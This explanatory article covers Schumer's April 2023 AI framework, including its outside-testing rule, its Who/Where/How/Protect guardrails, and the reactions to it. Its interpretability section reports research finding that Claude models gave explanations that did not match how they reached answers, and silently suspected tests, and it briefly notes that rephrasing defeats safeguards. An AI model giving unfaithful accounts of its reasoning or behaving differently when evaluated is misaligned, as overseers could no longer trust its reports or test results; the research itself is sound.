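# Schumer's April 2023 framework for AI regulation

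## The announcement and its setting

On 13 April 2023 Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York and then Majority Leader of the United States Senate, announced an outline for a law on artificial intelligence (the April framework). It would have required companies to let independent experts test AI systems before release. Schumer arranged the rest under four headings, which he called guardrails: Who, Where, How and Protect. He had already shown the framework to AI experts, and he meant to refine it with companies, academics, advocacy groups and officials before anyone wrote legislation. On 21 June he presented its successor, the SAFE Innovation Framework.

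The news site Axios broke the story in the morning with *Scoop*, in which an unnamed source with knowledge of the proposal said that Schumer had been circulating a broad framework among experts "in recent weeks". At 8:57 am Eastern time, the politics blog Political Wire quoted the story in *Schumer Lays Groundwork for AI Regulation* (2023). Schumer's office followed with a press release, which the Senate Democrats posted as *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*.

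That release is the closest thing to an official text of the April framework. It has fewer than 700 words and contains no bill text or definitions, and its only indications of timing are phrases such as "in the coming weeks". Schumer's office wrote that the framework "will require companies to allow independent experts to review and test" their systems. This wording can mislead, because the "comprehensive legislative proposal" had not yet been developed. David Shepardson of Reuters, in *US Senate leader Schumer calls for AI rules as ChatGPT surges*, put the same sentence in the conditional and added that Schumer had not yet drafted legislation.

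Arnold & Porter's *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023), an advisory to the law firm's clients four days later, took a similar view. It called the framework "bare scaffolding" and noted that Schumer had given no timeline. It also reported that Schumer's spokesperson had called the framework "the beginning of a broader effort" and said the effort might carry over into later Congresses, meaning 2025 or beyond. When Politico asked for more detail some weeks later for *It's got everyone's attention*, a spokesperson pointed to the original release, which had "most of what we are putting out at the moment".

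### What a Majority Leader can do with a plan

Schumer's April framework was an outline, which senators could not put on the calendar, amend or vote on. It still drew attention because Schumer ran the Senate's schedule.

The Senate Majority Leader heads the larger party. The Constitution does not mention the post, which developed by custom in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders*. The leader's power over legislation comes from two Senate customs, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019). When several senators want to speak, the presiding officer calls on the Majority Leader first. Any senator may move to take up a bill, but the others leave that motion to the Majority Leader or someone acting for the leader. A bill that a committee has approved therefore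 waits on the calendar until the leader proposes to bring it to the floor. As Majority Leader, Schumer could promise to propose an AI bill for floor consideration, which few other senators could do.

Schumer could not promise that a bill based on the framework would pass. The Senate has few rules that limit debate, and on most bills a simple majority cannot end it. Opponents can delay a vote by continuing to talk, or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. Senators can break a filibuster with a motion called cloture, which needs three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes in a full Senate of 100. According to the Congressional Research Service, cloture "almost always requires some bipartisan support". Even the motion to take up a bill is usually open to debate, so opponents can filibuster before the Senate begins to consider the bill. A cloture vote typically comes only after two more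 days of session, and if it succeeds, the Senate can still spend up to 30 more hours on the bill.

Schumer needed Republican votes, and the press release seems to have been written with that in mind. The word "bipartisan" is in its first paragraph, and further down Schumer "urges and welcomes" Republican colleagues to join. After the Senate, a bill would have needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Republicans held the majority, and then get the president's signature.

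### Washington after ChatGPT

Congress had turned to AI quickly after OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT the previous autumn. The program writes quick, fluent answers to almost any question. Shepardson reported that by April it had more than 100 million monthly users and had grown faster than any earlier consumer application. In late March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other well-known figures in technology published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The week before Schumer's announcement, President Joe Biden was asked about AI and said that companies should make sure their products were safe "before making them public".

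What the federal government had published so far was advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, had issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes a process that an organisation can follow to find and manage the risks of its AI systems. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, built on five principles:

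- safe and effective systems;
- protection against algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- access to a human alternative.

Both documents were voluntary. No general statute on AI existed, but older laws still applied. Arnold & Porter warned clients that federal agencies were starting to use those laws against the misuse of AI. Politico considered the closest thing to a general AI statute to be one section of a House privacy bill that had stalled in 2022 and nobody had yet reintroduced.

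On 11 April, two days before Schumer's announcement, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, requested public comment on AI accountability (NTIA, 2023). The full notice appeared on 13 April in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. It has 34 numbered questions, with answers due by 12 June. In question 18, the agency asked whether AI systems should be "released with quality assurance certifications, especially if they are higher risk". Akin Gump's *New AI Legislative Framework Announced* (2023) interprets this as a certification process that risky new models would go through before release.

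That is close to what Schumer proposed, though he had already settled on such a check and the agency was still asking whether to have one. The agency also raised practical questions that any testing rule would face: when in a system's life audits should take place, what they cost, and who should pay. It asked whether the lack of a federal AI law was itself a barrier to accountability. The answers would inform a report, and the agency did not propose any regulation. A binding requirement for outside testing across the industry would most likely have had to come from Congress.

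### China's draft rules

The press release mentions one event abroad, which also took place on 11 April. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or code. The comment period ran until 10 May, according to *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. DigiChina also published *Translation*, a full English version of the draft rules by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023).

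The draft would have required companies to submit a security assessment to the regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. They would also have been responsible for the legality of their training data and for whatever their systems produced, and they would have had to collect users' real identities. Generated content had to be true and accurate and to reflect "Socialist Core Values".

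Both plans called for a review of AI systems before launch. Under the Chinese draft, companies would report to the state, whose concerns included political content, while Schumer's outline called for independent experts to test the systems and for users to see the results. The plans were more alike on data. The Chinese draft would have let regulators demand a description of a model's training data, and Schumer also wanted companies to disclose where their data came from.

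Schumer's office described China's draft AI rules as "a wake-up call to the nation" and said that the United States must not let China "write the rules of the road". It attributed the rules to the Chinese Communist Party and called them China's approach to regulating AI, though the text was a regulator's draft with its starting date left blank. Some accounts went further and treated the draft as the cause of Schumer's plan. Lawyers at the firm Pillsbury wrote that his announcement "came in response to" China's framework.

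The dates do not support this, at least as an account of where the April framework came from. In the same paragraph as the wake-up call, Schumer's office said that he had been discussing and circulating the framework "for months now". Near the end of the release, the office gave a shorter period, saying he had shared his proposal with leading experts "over the previous weeks", which agrees with what the source told Axios. Perhaps the talks went back months and a written outline only weeks, though the office used the word "circulating" for the months as well. The evidence for the longer period is the office's own statement, but even a few weeks is longer than the two days between the Chinese draft and the announcement.

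China's draft may still have influenced the choice of day, and it certainly supplied some of the urgent language. But Schumer's office may also have published then because Axios had the story that morning, since offices commonly release what they have after a leak.

### The CHIPS and Science Act as a model

Akin Gump and Politico both reported that Schumer's staff compared the new effort to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that supports semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. The staff saw that act as a precedent for turning a loose outline into a law.

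Schumer first floated the semiconductor law in 2019, when it was "little more than an amorphous blob", as Politico put it, and Biden signed a very different version in August 2022. By then it had absorbed the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to raise investment in technology research. Schumer was among the lawmakers who introduced that bill, according to Wodecki's *Chuck Schumer Launches Bid to Legislate AI*. Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on technology policy at the Federation of American Scientists, recalled that the semiconductor law had also begun with "a very broad, big announcement" from Schumer, which then set the direction for everyone else. This history made the law an appealing and encouraging precedent for staff who had just published a page of generalities, especially because Schumer led the minority in 2019 and did not control the floor.

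In Bloomberg Government's *Schumer Says Congress May Give Support — and Guardrails — for AI* (2023), dated 19 April, Schumer presented the semiconductor law as a possible model for securing American supremacy in AI and countering Chinese advances. A month later he talked more about procedure, saying in an NPR story, Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023), that the law had "involved a lot of committees, inputs and views — much like AI will". He added that the overlap between the parties made it easier to bring both in "from the very beginning". Todd Young of Indiana, one of the Republicans working with him by then, had also worked closely with him on the semiconductor law. That law was an obvious model because Schumer needed 60 votes, and it was a recent bill on technology and China that had won them.

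The comparison is weaker on substance. The semiconductor law supported an industry, whereas the April framework would have put duties on one, and it is easier to build a coalition for support than for duties. The semiconductor law also took about three years from first announcement to signature. At that pace, an AI law would have arrived in 2026, after the 2023–2025 Congress had ended. The spokesperson's remark about later Congresses therefore looks realistic, but it fits poorly with a press release that opens with "time is of the essence".

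Schumer's personal role was also unusual. Mary Clare Jalonick of the Associated Press pointed out in June in *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'* (2023) that Senate leaders usually leave writing legislation to individual senators or committees. Schumer justified the exception by saying the issue was urgent, since companies had already put human-like chatbots on the market. He was not an obvious technology enthusiast and was known for carrying a flip phone, but Wodecki notes that he had earlier announced $20 million for an AI institute with the State University of New York at Buffalo.

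There was also a practical case for a leader taking charge, because no single Senate committee covers defence, commerce, education and the many other areas AI touches. But a leader who starts alone has to bring the committees in afterwards. According to Politico, almost nobody else in Congress knew of the plan before Schumer announced it. Those left out included the heads of key committees and the members of the Senate AI Caucus.

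## What the framework would have required

The April framework's one concrete duty would have required companies to let independent experts "review and test" an AI system before releasing it to the public or updating it, and to give users access to the results. In the release that the Senate Democrats posted, Schumer's office called "that disclosure" the foundation of the four guardrails. Taken literally, the phrase refers to showing users the results, not to the testing. This fits the rest of the framework, which relied mostly on companies disclosing information.

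As worded, the rule was weaker than it may seem. Companies had to "allow" experts to test their systems, but they did not have to hire any, and no expert was obliged to take part. The testing had to come before the launch, but Schumer's office gave no date for showing users the results. The rule also covered only public releases, so a company could have used a powerful system internally indefinitely without any outside test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public.

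The framework would have required companies to open their AI systems to independent experts, as Shepardson reported in a Reuters story that Insurance Journal (2023) also ran. Lawyers at Pillsbury misread the rule, telling clients that companies would have to "review and test their AI programs" and give users the results. That version leaves out the independent experts, who give the rule most of its value because a company that tests its own product can choose easy tests.

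### Who, Where, How and Protect

Schumer's office named the four guardrails and gave their purposes but did not define them, so a company could not have worked out what to publish. It wrote that Who, Where and How would inform users, give the government the data it needs to regulate, and make harm less likely. Protect was meant to align AI systems with American values and ensure that developers "deliver on their promise to create a better world".

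The usual definitions come from Axios, which listed four requirements that morning, apparently from its unnamed source. Axios did not label the requirements or mention outside testing. A trade-press article, PYMNTS's *Schumer Unveils Regulatory Framework for American AI Leadership*, matched each label to a requirement and credited the release for the definitions, although the release does not contain them. Arnold & Porter matched them in nearly the same way for its clients. Akin Gump was more careful and repeated only the labels and purposes. DLA Piper's *Senate majority leader drafting a proposed regulatory framework for artificial intelligence* (2023) gave the requirements without the labels.

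The labels are very probably matched to the right requirements, because both lists run in the same order and requirements such as "how it arrives at its responses" practically contain their labels. However, the definitions come from one anonymous source, whereas the testing rule is in Schumer's own release.

Under "Who," a company would identify who trained the algorithm and who its intended audience is. Experts testing a system can hardly judge whether it is safe enough without knowing whether children or engineers will use it. The trainer can be hard to name because the company that sells a product often did not train the model behind it. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields.

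"Where" meant the source of the system's data. Arnold & Porter mistakenly called this guardrail "What", and did so again two days later in *Schumer's AI Legislative Framework* (2023), though the meaning was the same. The definition didn't say how much detail a company would have to give, so either "public web pages" or a list of every site would have met it. Companies would presumably have preferred the shorter answer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they still usually limit what they share about training data. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. This guardrail would have changed what companies do if Congress had insisted on the more detailed answer.

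The "How" part of the framework called for an explanation of how the system arrives at its responses. DLA Piper narrowed this to "certain determinations", though the firm was summarising a press report and probably did not mean to limit the duty.

Protect is the vaguest of the four. In Axios's version it required "transparent and strong ethical boundaries". Arnold & Porter added a duty to protect customer information, which is in neither the release nor the Axios story. Schumer's office did not list the American values it meant, and Democrats and Republicans would probably have listed different ones. The Washington Examiner noted in *Schumer leads legislative effort to regulate AI* that Schumer did not define harm to users either. An outside expert cannot test a chatbot for American values until someone turns those values into questions with right and wrong answers.

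Schumer's public description of the framework left gaps. The outline he circulated, which experts had seen, might have filled some of them, but no public copy appears to exist.

### An illustration: a chatbot and its update

A hypothetical company wants to launch a chatbot that answers the public's questions about prescription medicines. It has licensed the underlying language model from a larger developer and trained it further on pharmacy leaflets.

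Before the launch, the company would have independent experts review and test the chatbot. "Review" seems to mean reading documents, and "test" seems to mean using the chatbot, for instance by asking about dangerous combinations of drugs and counting the wrong answers. Schumer's office did not say whether the experts would also get the model itself, the training data or the company's own test results. If they found that the chatbot was wrong about one combination in fifty, the company would post that figure where users could see it.

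Users would see the other disclosures too. Under Who, the company would name itself and presumably the larger developer, and say that the chatbot is for patients, not doctors. Under Where, it would name the leaflets, but it may not know what data the larger developer used. Under How, it would explain how the chatbot arrives at its answers. Under Protect, it might publish the chatbot's limits, such as a refusal to discuss overdoses. The government would also receive data, though Schumer's office did not say which data or which agency would get them.

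A month later, the company trains the chatbot to sound warmer because users have found it curt. Whether the experts have to review it again depends on what counts as an "update". If every change counts, even a corrected typo needs a review, and a fix for a dangerous answer has to wait for one while the dangerous version stays online. If only big changes count, the company will probably argue that a change in tone is small.

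That exemption would be a bad idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Evidently, a change that looks small can still be risky. Even a second round of testing could miss the increase in errors if the experts relied on standard tests.

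### What Schumer left open

The illustration assumes that the rule applied to chatbots. That was a safe assumption in April 2023, but Schumer's office referred only to "AI technologies", and Axios's examples ranged from text generators to social media feeds and airport face scans. Arnold & Porter could not tell whether the rule would cover only riskier applications, though it thought such a limit would match American policy and "emerging global norms". Without that limit, a spam filter would need the same outside review as the medicine chatbot.

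It is also unclear which company would have been responsible for testing when a chatbot company builds on a larger developer's model, since both might release something to the public. If the developer updates its model, every product that runs on it changes, and Schumer's office did not say whether each product would need new tests or one test of the model would be enough.

Schumer's office did not define "independent" either. Experts chosen and paid by the company would have had a reason to judge it leniently, and experts with no ties to it would have needed other funding. The Commerce Department was still asking the public who should pay for audits. Experts probably could not have done the work without funding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that independent researchers often lack the computing power and funds to study models as companies can.

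The release names no agency to enforce the rule and no penalty for breaking it, even for a company that turned the experts away. A health regulator, a consumer regulator or a new AI body could plausibly have overseen a medicine chatbot, and each would have applied the rule differently.

The largest gap is that the rule, as the release worded it, had no pass mark. The company could publish its figure of one wrong answer in fifty and launch the same day. The Commerce Department's question about certification at least implied a pass mark. Perhaps Schumer expected publicity to be enough, since a poor published result would put off customers and help anyone who later sued. But he said that the framework would prevent "potentially catastrophic damage to our country". A rule that lets a company release anything, so long as outsiders have tested it and users can read the results, seems too weak to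 do that.

Good test results would also have had limits. Testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and small changes in wording can defeat its safeguards. Researchers have got models to answer harmful requests by rephrasing the requests in the past tense, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A clean report on the medicine chatbot would have covered only the questions the experts thought to ask.

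### Explaining a single answer

The How guardrail could require a company to explain either how its system works in general or why it gave a particular answer. A general explanation would describe the data the company used and say that the model produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on what came before. Any developer could have written that in 2023, and it would be equally true of every answer. It would not tell a patient why a chatbot said that two drugs are safe together. Axios's wording covers both kinds of explanation, and the release does not specify which one Schumer wanted, though he kept explanation as an objective in June.

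Developers still cannot reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and what it has learned is spread across many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output.

The easy method is to ask the chatbot to explain its answer. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, called a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text often does not correctly describe what caused the answer. In one experiment they review, researchers included a suggested answer in the question and asked the model to justify its choice. The models usually gave the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from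 the American company Anthropic, reported using the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, about 39%.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that experiments of this kind can overstate the problem. Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. When researchers looked inside the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found it relied partly on something like a lookup table of rough sums. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

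Looking inside the model is slower but gives better evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the steps behind single answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a more readable stand-in that the researchers built for the model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This explains one answer, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

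Later work has covered a wider range of cases. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a related method to models' mistakes, to find out why a model preferred a wrong word to the right one. The method explained many of the mistakes, for instance by showing that the model had given too little weight to relevant context. Others remained unexplained, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

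*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) went further and turned a model's internal states into sentences. The team, at Anthropic, trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt state was to the original, the higher the description scored. The method has had practical successes. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

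The descriptions can also be false. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may mention a king who is not in the text. In its plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic says its researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other means. But the patient with two prescriptions needs a single claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of word fragments for every internal state it reads.

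The same work raises a doubt about pre-release testing. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this in its answers. The figure was below 1% in ordinary conversations. If a system can tell experts from the public, the experts' published results may not describe how it behaves with the public.

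Developers could easily have obeyed a law that required a general description, but they could not have given the reasons behind each answer in 2023 and still could not do so reliably today. Requiring those reasons might even have done harm, because the easiest way to comply would be to show users the chatbot's own explanation, which reads well but may be wrong. Independent experts could run a more modest check by adding a hint to a question, or reordering the options, and seeing whether the answer changes and whether the chatbot cites the hint or the new order in its explanation. Barez and colleagues list such checks among the ways to catch a false explanation, and experts could run them without seeing inside the model.

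## Reactions to the April announcement

Few of the people who commented on the April framework had read it. Schumer had met at least 100 AI experts by mid-May, according to *Congress wants to regulate AI* (2023), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. His office had shown the outline to some experts, but the people who commented publicly under their own names do not appear to have been among them and had only the press release or news stories about it.

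### In the Senate

Fox News Digital interviewed four Republican senators on 17 and 18 April, the week after the announcement. None had seen the proposal, so they commented on regulating AI in general, not on the guardrails or the testing rule.

Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most worried. He said he was "no expert" but was "really concerned about the trendline", and he thought regulation was "something we should look at". A month later he told NPR that he still had "to get educated". By then Schumer's plans intrigued him, and his main worry was AI's power to influence elections.

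Ted Budd of North Carolina agreed that Congress had a role but warned against acting "in haste". He wanted to hear more about Schumer's plan once it was more detailed. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a leading member of the Senate AI Caucus, said that the United States could not stop development while the rest of the world continued "at a hypersonic pace". He expected AI to help cure cancer and defend the country, and he expected adversaries to attack with it. Rounds's argument is a good one against the six-month pause that Musk and others had requested in March, which Schumer had not proposed. It would count against the April framework only if outside testing caused long delays to releases, and Schumer's office had not said how long testing would take.

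Marco Rubio of Florida, the top Republican on the Intelligence Committee, was interested but doubted that Congress could regulate AI "effectively".

Some observers took the interviews as a good sign for Schumer. RightsTech's *AI Regulations Could Be Brewing in Congress* (2023), a trade commentary based on press reports, suggested that a bill limited to transparency and disclosure might reach 60 votes, and an update cited the Fox interviews. Pillsbury told clients that Rubio and Budd had "expressed an interest in the framework", and the interviews support little more than that. Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so Schumer needed at least nine Republicans. The four interviewed had agreed only that the subject was worth discussing.

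Schumer was not assured of his own party's support either. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, told Politico that there were "lots of things that people just want to clarify". She expected many proposals from members and said "we'll take a look at all of them". Politico did not report whether she had seen the outline by then. Her committee often had the final say on technology bills, and in 2022 she had blocked a House privacy bill almost single-handedly, so her noncommittal answer mattered more than most senators' would have. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, another Democrat on the committee, thought AI bills should be able to cross the usual committee boundaries because AI would "affect everybody".

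### Rubio's objection

Rubio asked whether Congress could regulate "a capability that isn't really fully defined yet". He wondered whether a statute could be worded to cover AI at all, and still be flexible enough for later developments.

A statute has to name what it covers, and its words stay the same until Congress changes them. A 2023 law about chatbots might have missed whatever came next, while one covering all software that learns from data would have included spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told Politico that correcting a mistake in any AI law would take another act of Congress. Like the original law, that act would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

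Schumer's office had addressed Rubio's point before he raised it. In the release posted by the Senate Democrats, it promised a "flexible and resilient" policy framework that could change along with the technology. The source who briefed Axios also said the goal was adaptable rules.

Schumer's office did not explain how it would achieve this aim. Congress usually does so by putting a general duty in the statute and letting an agency write the details, which the agency can later change without a new law. The office had named no agency, and Congress would have had to grant that power explicitly. Politico reported that new AI rules from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, would almost certainly face a legal challenge from the technology lobby unless Congress gave the commission more authority. The parties would probably also have disagreed about how much to leave to an agency.

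Schumer's office had recognised the problem Rubio raised but had not solved it. The testing rule is less vulnerable to his objection than the rest of the framework. Congress can require outside testing without knowing what a system can do, and the same requirement could apply to kinds of systems that nobody had imagined in 2023, though it would still need to define which systems it covers. "American values", which Schumer's office had left undefined, would be harder to write into a lasting statute.

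*Chuck Schumer's Hasty Plan To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Ronald Bailey in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes a stronger version of the same objection. Bailey, who quoted from the release, argued that rules adopted early in a technology's life soon go out of date and are very hard to change, citing genetically engineered crops as an example. American regulators set up a system for overseeing these crops in 1986, but the first one did not reach the market until 1996. The developer of a fast-growing salmon applied for approval in 1995, and consumers could not buy the fish until 26 years later. According to Bailey, delays and costs of more than $100 million per crop variety drove out small companies and left a few giants in control.

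The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the salmon needed the government's approval, whereas Schumer's office had asked only for outside testing and published results. Testing could cause delays, but companies would not have needed a regulator's permission. Second, the regulators of 1986 based their system on existing pesticide and food safety laws, and Bailey wants something similar for AI. He cites John Villasenor, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, who argues that existing laws already cover many of the harms, as the Fair Housing Act does for discriminatory loan decisions. The history of biotech crops is therefore at least as much a warning about applying old laws to a new technology as about writing new ones.

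### How reporters, lawyers and policy specialists judged it

Shepardson of Reuters, working from Schumer's statement, called the plan "the most concrete step yet" towards possible US rules on generative AI. That description was fair on 13 April, when the alternatives were voluntary guidance and the Commerce Department's request for comments. Shepardson also warned that the plan could take months or more.

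Axios wrote that the focus on transparency matched what many AI experts had called for, "though many have advocated regulation to go much further". It did not name the experts or say what further steps they wanted.

The law firms had only public material to work from. Duane Morris' *The AI Update* (2023), a newsletter dated 18 April, described independent testing as the proposal's "centerpiece", consistent with the release. It also said the framework itself was expected in the coming weeks, but Schumer's office had promised only to refine it.

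Arnold & Porter, which had called the framework "bare scaffolding", thought a broad law would take "months (likely years)" because committees in both chambers would first have to educate their members and build a consensus. The firm expected narrower bills in the meantime, on topics such as transparency and bias. It also suggested that Schumer might be trying to move the debate "to the middle of the public square". If so, the lack of detail mattered less, since a loose outline gives more people a reason to join the debate. The firm encouraged its clients to take part, warning that companies that didn't might face a law that interfered with their products. Pillsbury gave similar advice. Law firms earn money from advising clients on proposed laws, so their interest in the framework is weak evidence that it would become law.

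Arnold & Porter credited the remark by Schumer's spokesperson about "a broader effort" to unnamed "reporting". Neither the Axios story nor Shepardson's contains it. It may come from Amanda Ottaway's article for the legal news service Law360, *Sen. Schumer Working To Craft Legislative Check On AI Boom* (2023), which cited a spokesperson's comments on AI and the workplace from Friday 14 April. Arnold & Porter's advisory came out the following Monday. The timing and readership fit, but the link is unconfirmed.

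Policy specialists were less patient with the lack of detail. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had made the hopeful comparison with the semiconductor law, called the plan "incredibly vague right now". Politico did not report whether he had seen more than the public material. Kaushik thought the plan might eventually become a Christmas tree on which lawmakers could hang their own AI measures, but he added, "I would not hold my hopes high for this Congress."

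### Researchers and advocates

On 14 April, the day after the announcement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, posted five policy ideas "since Senator Schumer is pushing for Congress to regulate AI" (Hendrycks, 2023). There is no sign that he had seen the outline, but his first idea was very close to Schumer's testing rule. He proposed mandatory "red teaming" before release, in which third parties deliberately look for dangerous flaws.

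Hendrycks specified more than Schumer's office had. He proposed that the testers get "x level of access for y months", which left both values blank but made clear that a law must set them. He also proposed a commission that would review major models before release, and compared this with Apple having to submit a prototype of each new iPhone to the Federal Communications Commission. His list also included internal audit teams that report to a company's board and an independent team to investigate accidents, as happens after plane crashes. These ideas show what going "much further" might have meant. Schumer's rule covered only testing and publication, and Hendrycks wanted oversight to continue after launch. In a reply the same day, Yo Shavit praised the list, especially if the rules covered only the most advanced systems, a distinction Schumer's office had not made.

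The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #3* (2023), dated 25 April, was hopeful about Schumer's plan. It noted that companies could ignore the White House's Blueprint and NIST's risk framework, and said that "a solution with more teeth could be on its way". Its only source for this was an Axios story that does not mention penalties, though any law would have had more force than voluntary guidance.

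Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, criticised the guardrails in *Schumer's AI regulations would stifle innovation and dampen free expression*, published in The Hill. He argued that the government should regulate how people use AI rather than how programmers build it. He said that code can be a form of expression, so controlling its development might violate the First Amendment, and that complicated rules would favour established companies over new ones.

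Straub's constitutional argument mostly concerns measures Schumer had not proposed. He objected to "entities chosen by the federal government" telling developers what a system may learn from, or reviewing a system before it starts to learn. Schumer's office had asked for testing before release, which comes after most of the training, and the "Where" part of the framework would have made companies disclose their data without restricting what they used. An objection to forced disclosure alone might have held up better, since courts can treat that as a free-speech problem too. Straub's point about competition is stronger, because the cost of outside testing would burden a small company more than Google, and Schumer's office had not said whether small companies would be exempt.

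Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed by how much Schumer's effort seemed to rely on audits, because they leave "under-resourced third parties" to police companies worth billions. She considered that a weak foundation and preferred measures such as local bans on facial recognition. The institute had not taken part in any conversations with Schumer's office when she spoke. Her remarks are undated and may refer to a later stage of his work.

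No civil rights group or labour union appears to have published a response to the April framework that spring. They had little to respond to, since the release mentions bias once and never mentions workers. Indifference might also explain the lack of responses.

### Companies and trade groups

The companies most likely to face the testing rule said little. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did not immediately comment to Reuters on 13 April, and OpenAI did not answer Politico's later questions about AI rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Politico that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured mandatory rules in general, but that when asked which ones, "he doesn't say".

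Craig Albright, who ran Washington lobbying for the software trade group BSA, knew only the "four bullet points" that Schumer had published and wanted "more specifics". According to Politico, Schumer's plan had caught the software industry's attention partly because he had got the semiconductor law passed.

BSA's own proposals were about AI legislation in general. In mid-May, its representatives met senators and House members to ask for rules on high-risk uses of AI, with a focus on bias and discrimination, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*. Albright had told Politico that decisions about housing, hiring, banking, healthcare and insurance might all count as "consequential", the term used in the stalled privacy bill. He and other software lobbyists considered that bill the best way to pass AI rules.

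The software industry had practical reasons to want a law. Chandler Morse of the software company Workday said that reasonable safeguards were "a way to build trust" with customers. BSA also feared that China, the European Union and the American states would write the rules if Congress did not, and it wanted to avoid a different law in each state. Duane Morris counted at least four state legislatures that had worked on AI bills in early 2023. Texas and Pennsylvania were considering a register of AI systems, and California was considering mandatory bias assessments.

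BSA's approach would regulate risky uses of AI, whereas Schumer's testing rule, as worded, would apply whenever a company released AI to the public. BSA's version would exempt a spam filter, but it might also not cover a general-purpose chatbot until someone used it to screen job applicants. The European Union was already debating this issue. Its draft AI Act focused on eight high-risk applications, and more than 50 experts had asked in a signed letter for it to cover general-purpose systems as well.

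The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, was more reluctant. Jordan Crenshaw, who led its technology centre, told Politico that Congress should first "do an inventory" of gaps in existing law and hold off on prescriptive rules.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, doubted that Congress would regulate AI through a single law. Speaking to Axios in May about AI legislation generally, he predicted separate bills on bias, privacy and interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings). "Big comprehensive bills, they're really hard to pass," he said. He was sponsoring a narrow bill himself, to restrict the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that too few people in Congress understood both computer science and law, and that the White House might get rules in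 place sooner by acting on its own.

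## From the April guardrails to the SAFE Innovation Framework

While lobbyists and law firms waited for details, Schumer began the consultation his office had promised. The early meetings that reporters noticed were with companies. In April he met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer introduces AI policy framework, calls for 'comprehensive legislation'*. On 26 April he spent more than an hour with Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and Twitter and had signed the March letter asking for a pause in AI development. They discussed AI, the economy and Tesla's plant in Buffalo, in Schumer's home state, according to The Hill's *Musk meets with Schumer on Capitol Hill* (2023). Musk noted in a tweet, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), that regulation had come, over time, to whatever affects public safety.

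In early May the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. Schumer told the Senate that day that he and his staff had met "close to 100 CEOs, academics, and more". He said nothing about guardrails or outside testing in the speech, which Senate Democrats posted as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Artificial Intelligence*. He also said that "before you put forward anything, you have to really know the issue", though he had put forward a framework about three weeks earlier.

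### The working group

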